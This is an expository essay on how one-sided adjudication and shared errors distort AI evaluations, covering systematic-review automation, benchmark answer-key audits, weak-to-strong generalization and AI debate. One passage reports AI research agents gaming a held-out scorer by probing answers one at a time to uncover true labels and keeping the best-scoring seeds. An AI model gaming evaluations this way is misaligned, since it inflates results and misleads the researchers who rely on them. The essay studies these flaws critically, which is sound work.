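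The new protocol could produce even lower figures, because a team's answer will count as right only if it matches the arbiter's. When the teams disagree, at most one can match, so their accuracies on the disputed elements can't total more than 100%. The protocol bases its sample size on a proportion of 83%. If one team reached that level on the disputed elements, the other could reach no more than 17%.

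The researchers could also report ordinary accuracy if the arbiter checked a random sample of 200 agreements. The study will have 4,400 independent data elements. If the teams agree on 77% of them, as in the earlier study, the arbiter will have about 1,000 disputes to judge, so the sample would add a fifth to that work. If 5% of the agreements turned out to be wrong, the researchers could correct each team's accuracy with a margin of error of a little over two points.

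*Analysis of Item‐Level Disagreement Between Researchers and ChatGPT on the PEDro Scale*, a physiotherapy study, used a similar design to compare ChatGPT with published reviews. The PEDro scale is an 11-item checklist for assessing the quality of a trial. The researchers collected ten reviews' scores for 243 trials and had GPT-5 rate the same trials. When ChatGPT and a review differed on an item, the researchers decided by consensus which was correct.

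ChatGPT had to give a brief reason for each score, which helped the team work out why disagreements arose. But the researchers had taken only scores from the reviews, so the arbiters had ChatGPT's reasons but not the original reviewers'. It would be fairer for the arbiters to rate each disputed item from the trial report before reading ChatGPT's reason.

### Answer keys from published reviews

Cao and colleagues (2025) made a stronger claim for AI in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. Their system, otto-SR, uses language models to choose studies for a review, extract the data and assess the risk of bias. They compared it with graduate-level researchers on the first two tasks.

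| | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| **Screening: sensitivity** | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| **Screening: specificity** | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| **Data extraction: accuracy** | 93.1% | 79.7% |

In screening, a reviewer decides which of the articles found by a search belong in the review. The test used 32,357 articles from five published reviews, and the answer key was the original authors' decisions after reading the full texts. Neither otto-SR nor the human researchers could influence this key, so the test doesn't have the circularity of discrepant analysis. The human researchers missed 18.3% of the studies the original authors had included, and otto-SR missed 3.3%.

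The original authors could have made mistakes too. If they overlooked an eligible study, anyone who found it would be counted as making a false positive error. Another part of the same project suggests this may happen fairly often. Cao and colleagues used otto-SR to reproduce and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for its rigorous methods, and it found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals. Two people reviewed every discrepancy. Any studies that both otto-SR and the original authors missed would not have come up, so there may be more than 114.

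For data extraction, Cao and colleagues used 4,495 data points from seven reviews. They created the answer key through blinded adjudication of the data in the original reviews. The abstract doesn't specify whether the arbiters checked data points everyone agreed on. *Trust, validation, and accountability*, a paper on AI in health technology assessment, repeats the accuracy figures and mentions the adjudicated standard, but doesn't specify this either.

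If the arbiters checked every data point on which either side differed from the original review, they would have missed only errors shared by both sides and the original review. Those errors would affect both sides equally, so they could change the 93.1% but not the ranking.

A one-sided check, in which the arbiters reviewed the original data only where otto-SR disagreed with it, would be worse. The gap would then widen by two data points each time otto-SR matched a mistake in the original review and the human researcher had the right answer. To explain the whole 13.4-percentage-point lead, this would have to happen on 6.7% of all data points, which would nearly double otto-SR's error rate. That seems unlikely if the system worked only from the trial reports.

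It would be more plausible if the underlying models had seen the published reviews during training. Gartlehner warned in a 2024 talk that a model may memorise data and appear better than it is, and that nobody knows how large the effect is. Memorised reviews could also help otto-SR with screening, since the answer key consists of the review authors' published choices. New reviews with unpublished answers would be a cleaner test.

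The strength of the claim also depends on which humans the AI was compared with. Graduate-level researchers scored 79.7% on extraction, while the human-only team in Gartlehner and colleagues' study scored 89.0%. The tasks and scoring differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, outperforming graduate-level researchers is weaker evidence than outperforming experienced review teams would be.

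Cao and colleagues have changed how they describe their results. In their first abstract, from June 2025, they concluded that language models can "autonomously conduct and update systematic reviews with superhuman performance" and equated two days of otto-SR's work with about 12 years of human work. In a later version, they dropped both claims and described the models' performance as "high". They also explained that two people verified the output behind the updated Cochrane analyses, including those that changed which results were statistically significant.

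The later wording fits the evidence better, but a May 2026 conference abstract by Cao still used the phrase "superhuman performance".

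## Benchmarks whose answers are rechecked only where models fail

One-sided checks like the one that could have made otto-SR look more accurate than it was are common in work on AI benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare models. Auditors who suspect mistakes in a benchmark's answer key usually ask experts to recheck the questions that models were marked wrong on, and rarely look at those that every model was marked right on.

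### What the recheck does to a score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the answer key is wrong on 50 of them, and a model's answers match the key on 880. Experts recheck only the 120 misses and find 40 where the key was wrong and the model was right, so the score rises from 88% to 92%. But the model also matched the key on the other 10 questions where the key was wrong, so its true accuracy is 91%.

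Suppose a second model also scores 88%, but its training data included the answer key and it memorised part of the key, including 30 of the 50 wrong answers.

| | First model | Model that memorised the key |
|---|---|---|
| **Original score** | 88% | 88% |
| **Key errors found among its 120 misses** | 40 | 20 |
| **Score after the recheck** | 92% | 90% |
| **Wrong answers in the key that it matched** | 10 | 30 |
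| **True accuracy** | 91% | 87% |

As with shared errors in discrepant analysis, a model's score still includes the points it got by matching wrong answers in the key. The recheck cuts the error in the first model's score from three points to one, but increases the error in the second model's score from one point to three. The first model's true lead is four points, but its lead in the rechecked scores is only two.

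Some real models may resemble the second one. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with apparently wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. They can't tell whether the model had trained on the benchmark questions or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark. If 50 of the key's 1,000 answers were wrong, those rates would inflate a rechecked score by 3.9 and 1.9 points.

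Auditors can reduce the problem by having the experts check every question that either model missed. The only errors left in the answer key are then those where both models gave the key's wrong answer. There can be at most 10 of these, so the memorising model's score can't exceed 88%.

### A human lead that disappeared

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers have used for over a decade to test image recognition. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that one model made on about 20,000 of its images. A panel of five decided not to count 298 of them as mistakes because the model was right, the label was wrong or the case was unclear. This raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%.

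Earlier researchers had tested human labellers on 1,000 of the images. The best labeller's score rose from 97.3% to 97.4%, and the model now scored 97.8% on the same 1,000.

Vasudevan and colleagues had a new panel review the model's mistakes, but they only rescored the human's old answers with the new labels. An earlier panel had already judged the human's answers and most of the model's. But when the new panel rechecked the 536 model mistakes that remained after its first round of review, it cleared another 158, or 29%. If a recheck had also cleared 29% of the human's 27 mistakes, the human would have scored about 98.1% and stayed ahead.

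That is only a guess, and it depends on a few images. A newer model in the same paper scored 98.6% on the 1,000 images and would have won anyway. Its overall score rose from 98.1% to 98.6% after the panel reviewed the model's new answers, so a model whose misses nobody has reviewed can look half a point worse than it is. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that they never checked images where every model they evaluated matched a wrong label.

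### Recent audits of language-model benchmarks

For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues gave questions from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They call their count of benchmark errors a lower bound, because this method misses a bad question if all the models give the answer in the key.

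Pooling the misses of several models helped find more bad questions. In a sample of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Vendrow and colleagues removed 26 and corrected the answer to one more. Leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K at the time, which means about 15 misses in 300, so rechecking only one such model's misses would have left at least about 12 of the 27 bad questions in place.

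When most models score this well, errors left in the answer key can decide their ranking. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) makes this argument about a test of word meanings. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before researchers revised the benchmark and second from the top afterwards.

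In *Jais 3* (2026), the developers of an Arabic-centred model also reviewed questions that at least one of several models had failed. They removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions, or 5.3%. The share removed ranged from 0.6% on one benchmark to 18.2% on another. They too note that this method can't detect defects in questions that all the models answered correctly.

In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance released an audit of MMLU, a widely used test of academic subjects. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran 12 models on 5,406 questions, and the answer key was wrong on 63 of the 69 disputed questions. Those 63 are 1.2% of all the questions, while *Jais 3* cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. The larger figure includes faults such as missing context, which may explain most of the difference,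 but some of the difference could come from wrong keys that matched the models' answers.

The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the resolved disputes. Auditors still need to check shared answers, since models tend to make the same errors. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) also found this for questions about images.

### Coding tests as an answer key

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects. For each task, a model reads a description of a problem and changes the code. It succeeds if the new code passes hidden tests. These tests serve as the answer key, but they can reject good code or accept bad code.

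OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model didn't consistently solve over 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly tests that required details or features missing from the task description.

The 59.4% figure is the share of faulty tasks among only the 138 reviewed. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The review didn't cover the other 362, where tests that accept bad code are most likely to be found. Engineers had vetted all 500 tasks in 2024 but missed the faults in these 82.

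OpenAI also found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the software's release notes. Its code may well have worked, but passing the test depended on its training data. On a 500-task benchmark, 31 passes add 6.2 percentage points to the model's score, and rechecking only its failures would not remove any of them.

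OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that examined the tasks, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Engineers judged 249 of these broken, while a separate review that relied more on AI agents counted 200. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

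The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so it had failed 144. If 249 tasks are broken, it passed at least 105 of them, or at least 56 on the lower count. Some of those passes may have come from lenient tests. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the fault the engineers chose most often was tests that let incomplete fixes through.

Other audits didn't filter the tasks first. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that a check of the whole set found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable, not counting lenient tests. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, reviewed attempts at 30 randomly chosen tasks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve found that the tests gave the wrong verdict on about a third of the attempts. Random selection is the right approach, but 30 tasks is a small sample and Datacurve gains if people distrust SWE-Bench Pro.

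### Forgiving the experts' mistakes

Selective rechecking can also raise people's scores. GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are meant to be hard to answer with a web search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, and skilled people from other fields got 34%. Discounting clear mistakes that the experts recognised in retrospect raises their score to 74%, according to the benchmark catalogue labindex.pages.dev.

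If the discounted answers count as correct, the experts regain nine of the 35 points they lost. This higher score is useful evidence about the answer key. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* notes that many of the experts' errors came from the difficulty of the questions rather than disagreement about the right answer.

The 74% figure overstates how well experts perform. It gives them credit for slips they recognised after seeing the answer, but a model's score includes no such allowance, even though a model might also recognise some of its slips if shown the answer. The figure also restores marks for slips without removing any for lucky guesses. On questions with four options, experts who guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer could score 65% by knowing only 53% of the answers.

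Developers now usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* states that a question qualified only if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not. The actual rule must have been looser, since labindex.pages.dev lists the experts' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3% rather than 100%. Perhaps a question could also qualify if an expert answered it incorrectly but later recognised the mistake.

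Choosing questions this way should remove many questions with wrong answer keys, because two experts are unlikely to match a wrong key by chance. But it inflates the scores of the experts whose answers decided which questions stayed. Suppose all the questions were equally hard and each expert had a 65% chance of getting any of them right. Two experts would score 100% on the questions they both answered correctly, while a third would still score 65% on them. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the effect on Diamond is smaller, but a new expert would probably score below 81.3%.

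The AI's apparent lead depends heavily on the choice of expert baseline. The top score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra. The same page gives 65% for experts, which implies a lead of 31 points, but the 65% comes from the wider set of questions. Against the 81.3% baseline, the lead is 15 points. If 81.3% is too high for a typical expert, the model's lead over one is larger.

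The model's score is uncertain too. labindex.pages.dev cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of the Diamond questions, or about 16, may be invalid. GPT-6 Astra missed only about seven questions, so if the estimate is right, it matched the answer key on at least eight invalid ones. An auditor who rechecked only the questions it missed would not find those invalid questions.

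### Why auditors start with the failures

Starting with the failures makes sense when auditors' time is short. In the 1,000-question example, a third of the questions the first model missed have wrong keys, compared with one in 88 of those it passed. An auditor who read the 120 missed questions would find 40 key errors, but would expect to find only six in 120 questions chosen at random.

Land and Bikel used a more refined method and found faulty questions even more concentrated among those they flagged. They collected answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks and flagged questions where stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to match the key. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others.

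Land and Bikel flagged 874 of the 19,164 questions they analysed. An estimated 710 of the flagged questions were faulty, as were about 550 (3%) of the rest. Checking only the flagged questions would therefore miss more than two-fifths of the faulty ones. These counts are rough, because an AI model made the final judgements. They also leave out 1,685 questions on which every model except the reward models had given the same answer. Truong and colleagues, who used related statistics to guide human reviewers, found that up to 84% of flagged questions were faulty, but that no single method caught every faulty question.

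The advantage can be much smaller. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), which uses another way of flagging suspect labels, 31.5% of flagged examples had errors, only about 1.7 times the rate among random ones. The error count also depended heavily on which model judged the examples. One AI model confirmed 191 errors, but all three models used as judges agreed on only 38.

Model failures are a poor guide to errors in an answer key when those errors are consistent. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes this problem in a benchmark of scanned documents. Models trained on its labels learn the same mistaken conventions and apply them confidently, so software that looks for disagreement between a model and the labels doesn't flag the errors. Models that never trained on the collection are a better check. A full review takes a lot of work, though, and the one in this paper took seven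 people about two years.

Wrong answer keys also concentrate among model failures while a benchmark is being built. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, rejected any that leading models could already answer. A question with a wrong key tends to pass this filter because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. In the 1,000-question benchmark, keeping only the first model's 120 misses would have raised the share of wrong keys from 5% to 33%. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers wrong or misleading, and this filter may be part of the reason.

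Hard questions are also hard to check. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that experts had written and vetted. By June, Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

### Checking the passes too

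Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail and a second score on any cleaner subset of its questions. If that subset excluded only the errors found among failures, the second score would still be too high. For example, if auditors deleted the 40 questions with wrong answer keys found among the first model's failures, instead of correcting them, the model would score 880 out of 960, or 91.7%, but its true accuracy on those 960 questions is 90.6%.

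The auditors could instead add a random sample of the passes. If they read 200 of the 880, they should find two or three wrong keys for the first model and about seven for the one that memorised the answer key. Each wrong key found would represent 4.4 questions, so it would change the estimated accuracy by almost half a point. The estimate wouldn't be precise enough to separate two models with similar accuracy, but it would probably reveal a model that had matched dozens of wrong answers.

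*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) applies the same idea to its audit of CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce known security flaws in software. Language models checked the benchmark's tasks for inconsistencies in two rounds, and experts settled the 107 tasks on which the rounds disagreed. Reviewers then took a blind sample of 90 of the 1,400 tasks on which the rounds agreed, with extra weight on those the models had marked as inconsistent.

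The reviewers found two wrong verdicts, both among 25 tasks sampled from a group of 149. Weighted by the size of that group, this implies about 12 wrong verdicts in all 1,400 tasks, or 0.85%, compared with an unweighted rate of 2.2%. The paper rightly doesn't treat 0.85% as an upper limit. The reviewers found no errors in the other 65 sampled tasks, but those represent the remaining 1,251 tasks, and a sample of 65 could easily contain no errors even if the true error rate were 2% or 3%.

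## Tests of strong models trained by weaker supervisors

Benchmark auditors can usually find experts who know the right answers, but researchers who train AI to do things no person can do won't have that option. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a way to study this problem early, using a weak AI model in place of the human supervisor. The weak model labels examples, a much stronger model learns from those labels, and the researchers check whether the stronger model outperforms the weak one.

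The student could learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped it wouldn't, because a strong model may already know how to do the task and need the labels only to learn which task people want it to do.

### The performance gap recovered

The test compares three models. The supervisor is a small model trained on true labels. The student is a large model trained on the supervisor's labels. The ceiling is the same large model trained on true labels, which shows what it can do with good supervision. The measure of success is

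performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is a model's accuracy. The result is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as the ceiling.

When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Results were worse on other tasks, and students learning to predict which chatbot responses people prefer usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

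Burns and colleagues scored all three models against true labels on held-out questions. Errors that the student shared with its supervisor therefore counted as errors, so the results don't have the flaw of discrepant analysis. They looked at true labels many times while developing their methods, but held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks as a safeguard. They point out that nobody will have true labels for tasks that people can't evaluate.

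### An answer key built from disputes

Suppose researchers have such a task and an arbiter that can answer only a limited number of questions, perhaps a panel that spends days on each one. They might be tempted to use discrepant analysis, in which the arbiter judges only the questions on which the student and the supervisor differ. They also lack the labels to train a ceiling model, so they need a substitute, such as a strong model trained on a small set of verified answers.

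In an example with 100 yes/no questions, the supervisor is right on 70, the student on 78 and the ceiling model on 90, so the true fraction of the gap recovered is 8/20, or 0.4. The supervisor and the student are both wrong on 15 questions. They disagree on 22, and a perfect arbiter finds the student right on 15 of those and the supervisor on 7.

The resulting key is right on 85 questions and wrong on the 15 where the supervisor and the student share an error. The supervisor and the student each gain 15 points for matching those wrong answers. The ceiling model makes 10 errors, 7 of them on those 15 questions. It gains a point for each of those 7 but loses a point for each of the 8 it got right.

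| | True accuracy | Score against the adjudicated key |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor** | 70% | 85% |
| **Student** | 78% | 93% |
| **Ceiling** | 90% | 89% |
| **Gap recovered** | 0.4 | 2.0 |

The student now appears to have recovered twice the gap and to be four points better than a model that actually beats it by 12 points.

The student's lead over the supervisor is still correct, at eight points. The whole error is in the other half of the fraction. If *u* is the share of questions on which the ceiling model corrects a shared error, then

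apparent gap recovered = (student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor − 2*u*)

with true accuracies on the right-hand side. Here that is 8/(20 − 16). The ceiling model makes only 10 errors, so it must correct at least 5 of the 15 shared ones, and the gap recovered can't appear smaller than 0.8. If it corrected 10, it would tie with the supervisor and the formula would divide by zero. If it corrected 12, the gap recovered would be −2.0.

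*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) notes that the measure usually falls between 0 and 1, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) treats the ceiling model's performance as an upper bound. A value of 2.0 should therefore make researchers suspicious, whereas 0.8 would look like an ordinary success. However, values above 1 can be genuine, for instance if the ceiling model had too few true labels to learn from.

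A better student would score lower on the same key. Suppose a new training method produces a student that corrects 5 of the 15 shared errors and otherwise gives the same answers as the old one. Its true accuracy is 83%, but those 5 corrections count as wrong under the old key, so the new student scores 88%, compared with 93% for the old one. Researchers who reused the key to compare training methods would reject the better method.

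Shared errors are probably common in this kind of training. Burns and colleagues found that, in many cases, students trained in the simplest way agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right. On yes/no questions, the two models can't both be right more often than the supervisor is, so the excess agreements must be shared errors. In the example, the models agree on 78 questions and the supervisor is right on 70, so they share at least 8 errors.

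Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors. Their students had not specifically learned to imitate small models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, which is another reason for caution when the supervisor is an AI.

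The example can be corrected if the arbiter judges every question on which any two of the three models differ, which means 30 to 33 questions instead of 22. The key then contains only the 7 errors that all three models share. Every score is seven points too high, but the gap recovered is (85 − 77)/(97 − 77), or 0.4, which is the correct value.

### Whether disagreement means improvement

Researchers without an arbiter might hope to learn something from the disagreements alone. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a result that seems to make this possible. It applies to tasks where models predict numbers and researchers measure error as the average squared difference from the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's. Under certain assumptions,

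student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

In other words, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it.

The theorem assumes that the student finds the best fit to the supervisor's labels among all the functions it can learn. These functions must form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. This holds if training adjusts only a final linear layer. The most important assumption is that the set includes the true function, so the student could learn it exactly if it had the right labels.

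An example with two predictions shows why this last assumption matters. Suppose the student can predict any number for the first item but always predicts 0 for the second, and the supervisor's labels are 3 and 4. The closest the student can get is 3 and 0, which gives a misfit of 16 (summing the squared differences instead of averaging them).

| True values | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Change |
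|---|---|---|---|
| **0 and 0** | 25 | 9 | 16 better |
| **0 and 4** | 9 | 25 | 16 worse |

In the first row, the student can represent the truth, and it avoids a mistake because it can't copy the supervisor's second label. In the second row, the supervisor's second label is right, but the student can't learn it. The labels, the student's predictions and the misfit are the same in both rows, so a researcher who doesn't know the truth can't tell which row applies.

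In experiments by Charikar and colleagues, students improved by roughly the misfit on synthetic data and three sets of molecular measurements. When the researchers swapped the models' roles on synthetic data, so that the more capable model supervised the less capable one, the students got worse by roughly the misfit. The same happened without a swap when they cut the pretraining data from 20,000 examples to 1,250. With so little data, the larger network, which served as the strong model, had learned less useful features than the smaller one.

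The theorem still holds approximately if the student can come close to the truth, with an extra error term that shrinks as the student gets closer. Charikar and colleagues also suggest using the theorem to choose between supervisors, by picking the one whose error minus the misfit is smallest. This rule picked the best student on two of the three molecular datasets. On the third, the chosen student had an error of 5.00, while the best available had 3.84. The rule requires each supervisor's true error, so it still needs true labels.

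Later work extends the theorem to more kinds of task. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, cover classification with the usual training objective. They also relax the convexity requirement by letting the student combine several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks to zero as the number of models grows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a similar result for predicted probability distributions, again under assumptions, and finds that a poor supervisor limits what the student can achieve.

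If a researcher knows only that a student and its supervisor disagree on 22% of yes/no questions, the student could be anywhere from 22 percentage points more accurate than the supervisor to 22 points less accurate. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image recognition on photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, and the student was less accurate than its weak supervisor on 11 of them.

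### Why more unlabelled data doesn't help

Collecting more examples or more supervisors may not solve this problem. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that even unlimited unlabelled data may not be enough. The proof constructs two possible worlds where the truth differs, but the supervisors' labels and the students' learned predictions are the same in both worlds. Learning from the first supervisor raises the error by 1 in one world and lowers it by 3 in the other. Any method that doesn't use true labels has at least a 50% chance, in one of the two worlds, of misjudging whether learning from that supervisor raises or lowers the error.

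If the truth were one unit higher on every example, every supervisor's error would be one unit lower, but all the labels would stay the same. Comparing the supervisors' labels therefore shows how their errors differ, but not what error they share. This shared error is the numerical equivalent of supervisors giving the same wrong answer to a yes/no question.

In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 true labels gave a 90% chance of correctly judging whether training would help, even with 256 candidate supervisors, provided that all the candidates involved the same underlying question. When the questions were independent, the number needed rose from 175 labels for two candidates to 749 for 256. These figures depend on the size of the gains and the noise in the labels. The theory covers only squared error and students that learn linearly, and all the experiments are synthetic.

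In the example with 100 questions, the student is right in 15 of every 22 disputes. In a larger test with the same rates, knowing the true answers to about 60 disputes would give a roughly 80% chance of showing that the student beats its supervisor.

### Scores that need no answer key

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* tests chess evaluations and forecasts for errors that can be found without knowing the right answer. A model that gives an event a higher chance of happening by June than by December must have made a mistake, even if nobody knows the right probabilities. But a model can pass every such check and still be wrong, and a student that has learned its supervisor's consistent mistakes may well do so.

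*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* scores models by how well their answers help to predict one another, a method designed to reward honest and informative answers. Malicious training had made a model with 8 billion parameters less truthful, and rewards based on this method restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the model that produced the rewards was about one-sixtieth of its size. The method also resisted deception better as the gap in ability between the models grew. These results are promising for detecting lies, but the method probably does less to detect honest mistakes that models share, because those also make their answers predictable.

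Models can also be trained without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes a model on labels the model generates itself, chosen so that they all seem to express a single concept. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained without human labels scored about as well on average as one trained with them, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

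However, the single concept might not be the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use no labels or labels only for easier tasks. When the task was to judge whether public statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On maths problems, adding a note that a character agreed with one of the two solutions cut most methods' accuracy by more than ten points.

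Two models that both sort statements by political leaning would share many errors. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, but they warn that any method used where true labels are missing could fail without anyone noticing. They recommend developing such methods on test sets that have true labels and include these difficulties.

### Getting and protecting true labels

A sound test therefore needs true labels for some questions of the kind that matters, including some on which the student and the supervisor agree. Labels for easier questions are a weaker substitute, because the two models may share fewer errors on them. When no single person can answer a question, the method of Yin and colleagues, in which specialists only rule out answers, may still estimate each model's accuracy.

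Researchers also have to keep the true labels away from whoever is developing the training method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents search for better weak-to-strong methods. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a chat preference dataset. The agents recovered 97% within five days. A remote server held the true labels and returned only the share of the gap recovered, so shared errors couldn't inflate the result.

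But the agents could submit answers without limit, and some exploited this. They trained models from many random starting points and kept the one that scored best. They also changed one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the true label. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become part of the development process, and they recommend testing the agents' ideas on new datasets.

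They did this themselves for two of the ideas. The best one also worked on maths and coding, while the other worked on maths but not coding. When they tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production system, it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They needed the true labels to learn this. One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93% of the gap on the chat data, gave much more weight to training examples where the supervisor agreed with a signal from inside the student. An answer key that assumed agreements were correct could have made that method look good whether or not it worked.

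The test also needs enough questions, because the measure divides by the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model, which may be small. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that a supervisor solved 11.4% of 500 maths problems and a ceiling model solved 19.6%. That gap of 8.2 points is only 41 problems, so each additional problem the student solves raises the share of the gap recovered by more than two percentage points. On a larger set of problems, the gap between the same two models was 10.8 points. The paper concludes that the smaller set is reliable enough, which may be true for large differences between methods but is doubtful for small ones.

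Researchers who have some true labels should also check whether the student would do better if it were trained on those labels instead. A student that recovers much of the gap from weak labels may still be a poor choice if a few hundred true labels would have produced a better model. *Discrepancies are Virtue* proposes a separate measure for this comparison.

Even a few reliable labels may be impossible to get for some tasks. The forum post *automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that judging whether an advanced AI is safe involves tasks with no clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

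The labels don't have to be perfect, though, if their errors are unrelated to the models' errors. Suppose a noisy laboratory measurement gives the right yes/no answer 75% of the time, regardless of which models are right. Scored against it, the supervisor, student and ceiling model in the example would get 60%, 64% and 70%. All three scores are too low, but the gap recovered, 4/10, is exactly right. The adjudicated key was right more often, on 85% of the questions, but it gave a gap recovered of 2.0 because the student and the supervisor shared all of its errors. With the noisy measurement, researchers would need about four times as many questions to measure the student's lead over its supervisor as precisely as they could with perfect labels.

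## Tests of debate between AI systems

A weak supervisor might judge a strong model's answers better if a second strong model pointed out the first one's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way. Two systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A human judge, who may know far less than either system, then decides which one gave more true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the proposal rests on the claim that lying in it is harder than refuting a lie.

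### Why undisputed claims pass

One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting the prime numbers in a huge range. Suppose the range runs up to a million. One debater, Alice, gives a total for the whole range and another for the lower half. If the other debater, Bob, thinks the total is wrong, he says which half contains the mistake. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

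The judge never looks at the other 999,999 numbers. This saves the judge work, but it also makes debate resemble discrepant analysis. If Alice and Bob both believe that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13), Bob doesn't object and the judge accepts the wrong total.

Irving and colleagues' rules allow both debaters to open with the same answer. They also point out that debates are unnecessary after training, because the system can state its answer directly. Any error the debaters still share at that point reaches the user without a judge having considered it.

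Suppose two copies of a model answer 1,000 yes/no questions. They agree on 800 of them, and 80 of those shared answers are wrong. They debate the other 200, and the judge picks the right side in 170. The final answers are right on 890 questions (720 + 170), or 89%. Counting every agreement as correct would give an accuracy of 97%.

Debate still helps in this example, since each copy alone would be right on 82% of the questions on average. But even with a perfect judge, true accuracy would rise only to 92%.

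### Assigned sides

Most experiments test the judge on disagreements that the researchers create. Researchers take questions with known answers, assign one debater to the right answer and the other to a wrong one, and count how often the judge chooses correctly. The debaters can't agree on a wrong answer, so no shared error goes undetected, and the judge's choices can be checked against the known answers. However, the judge may do better or worse on disagreements that arise naturally.

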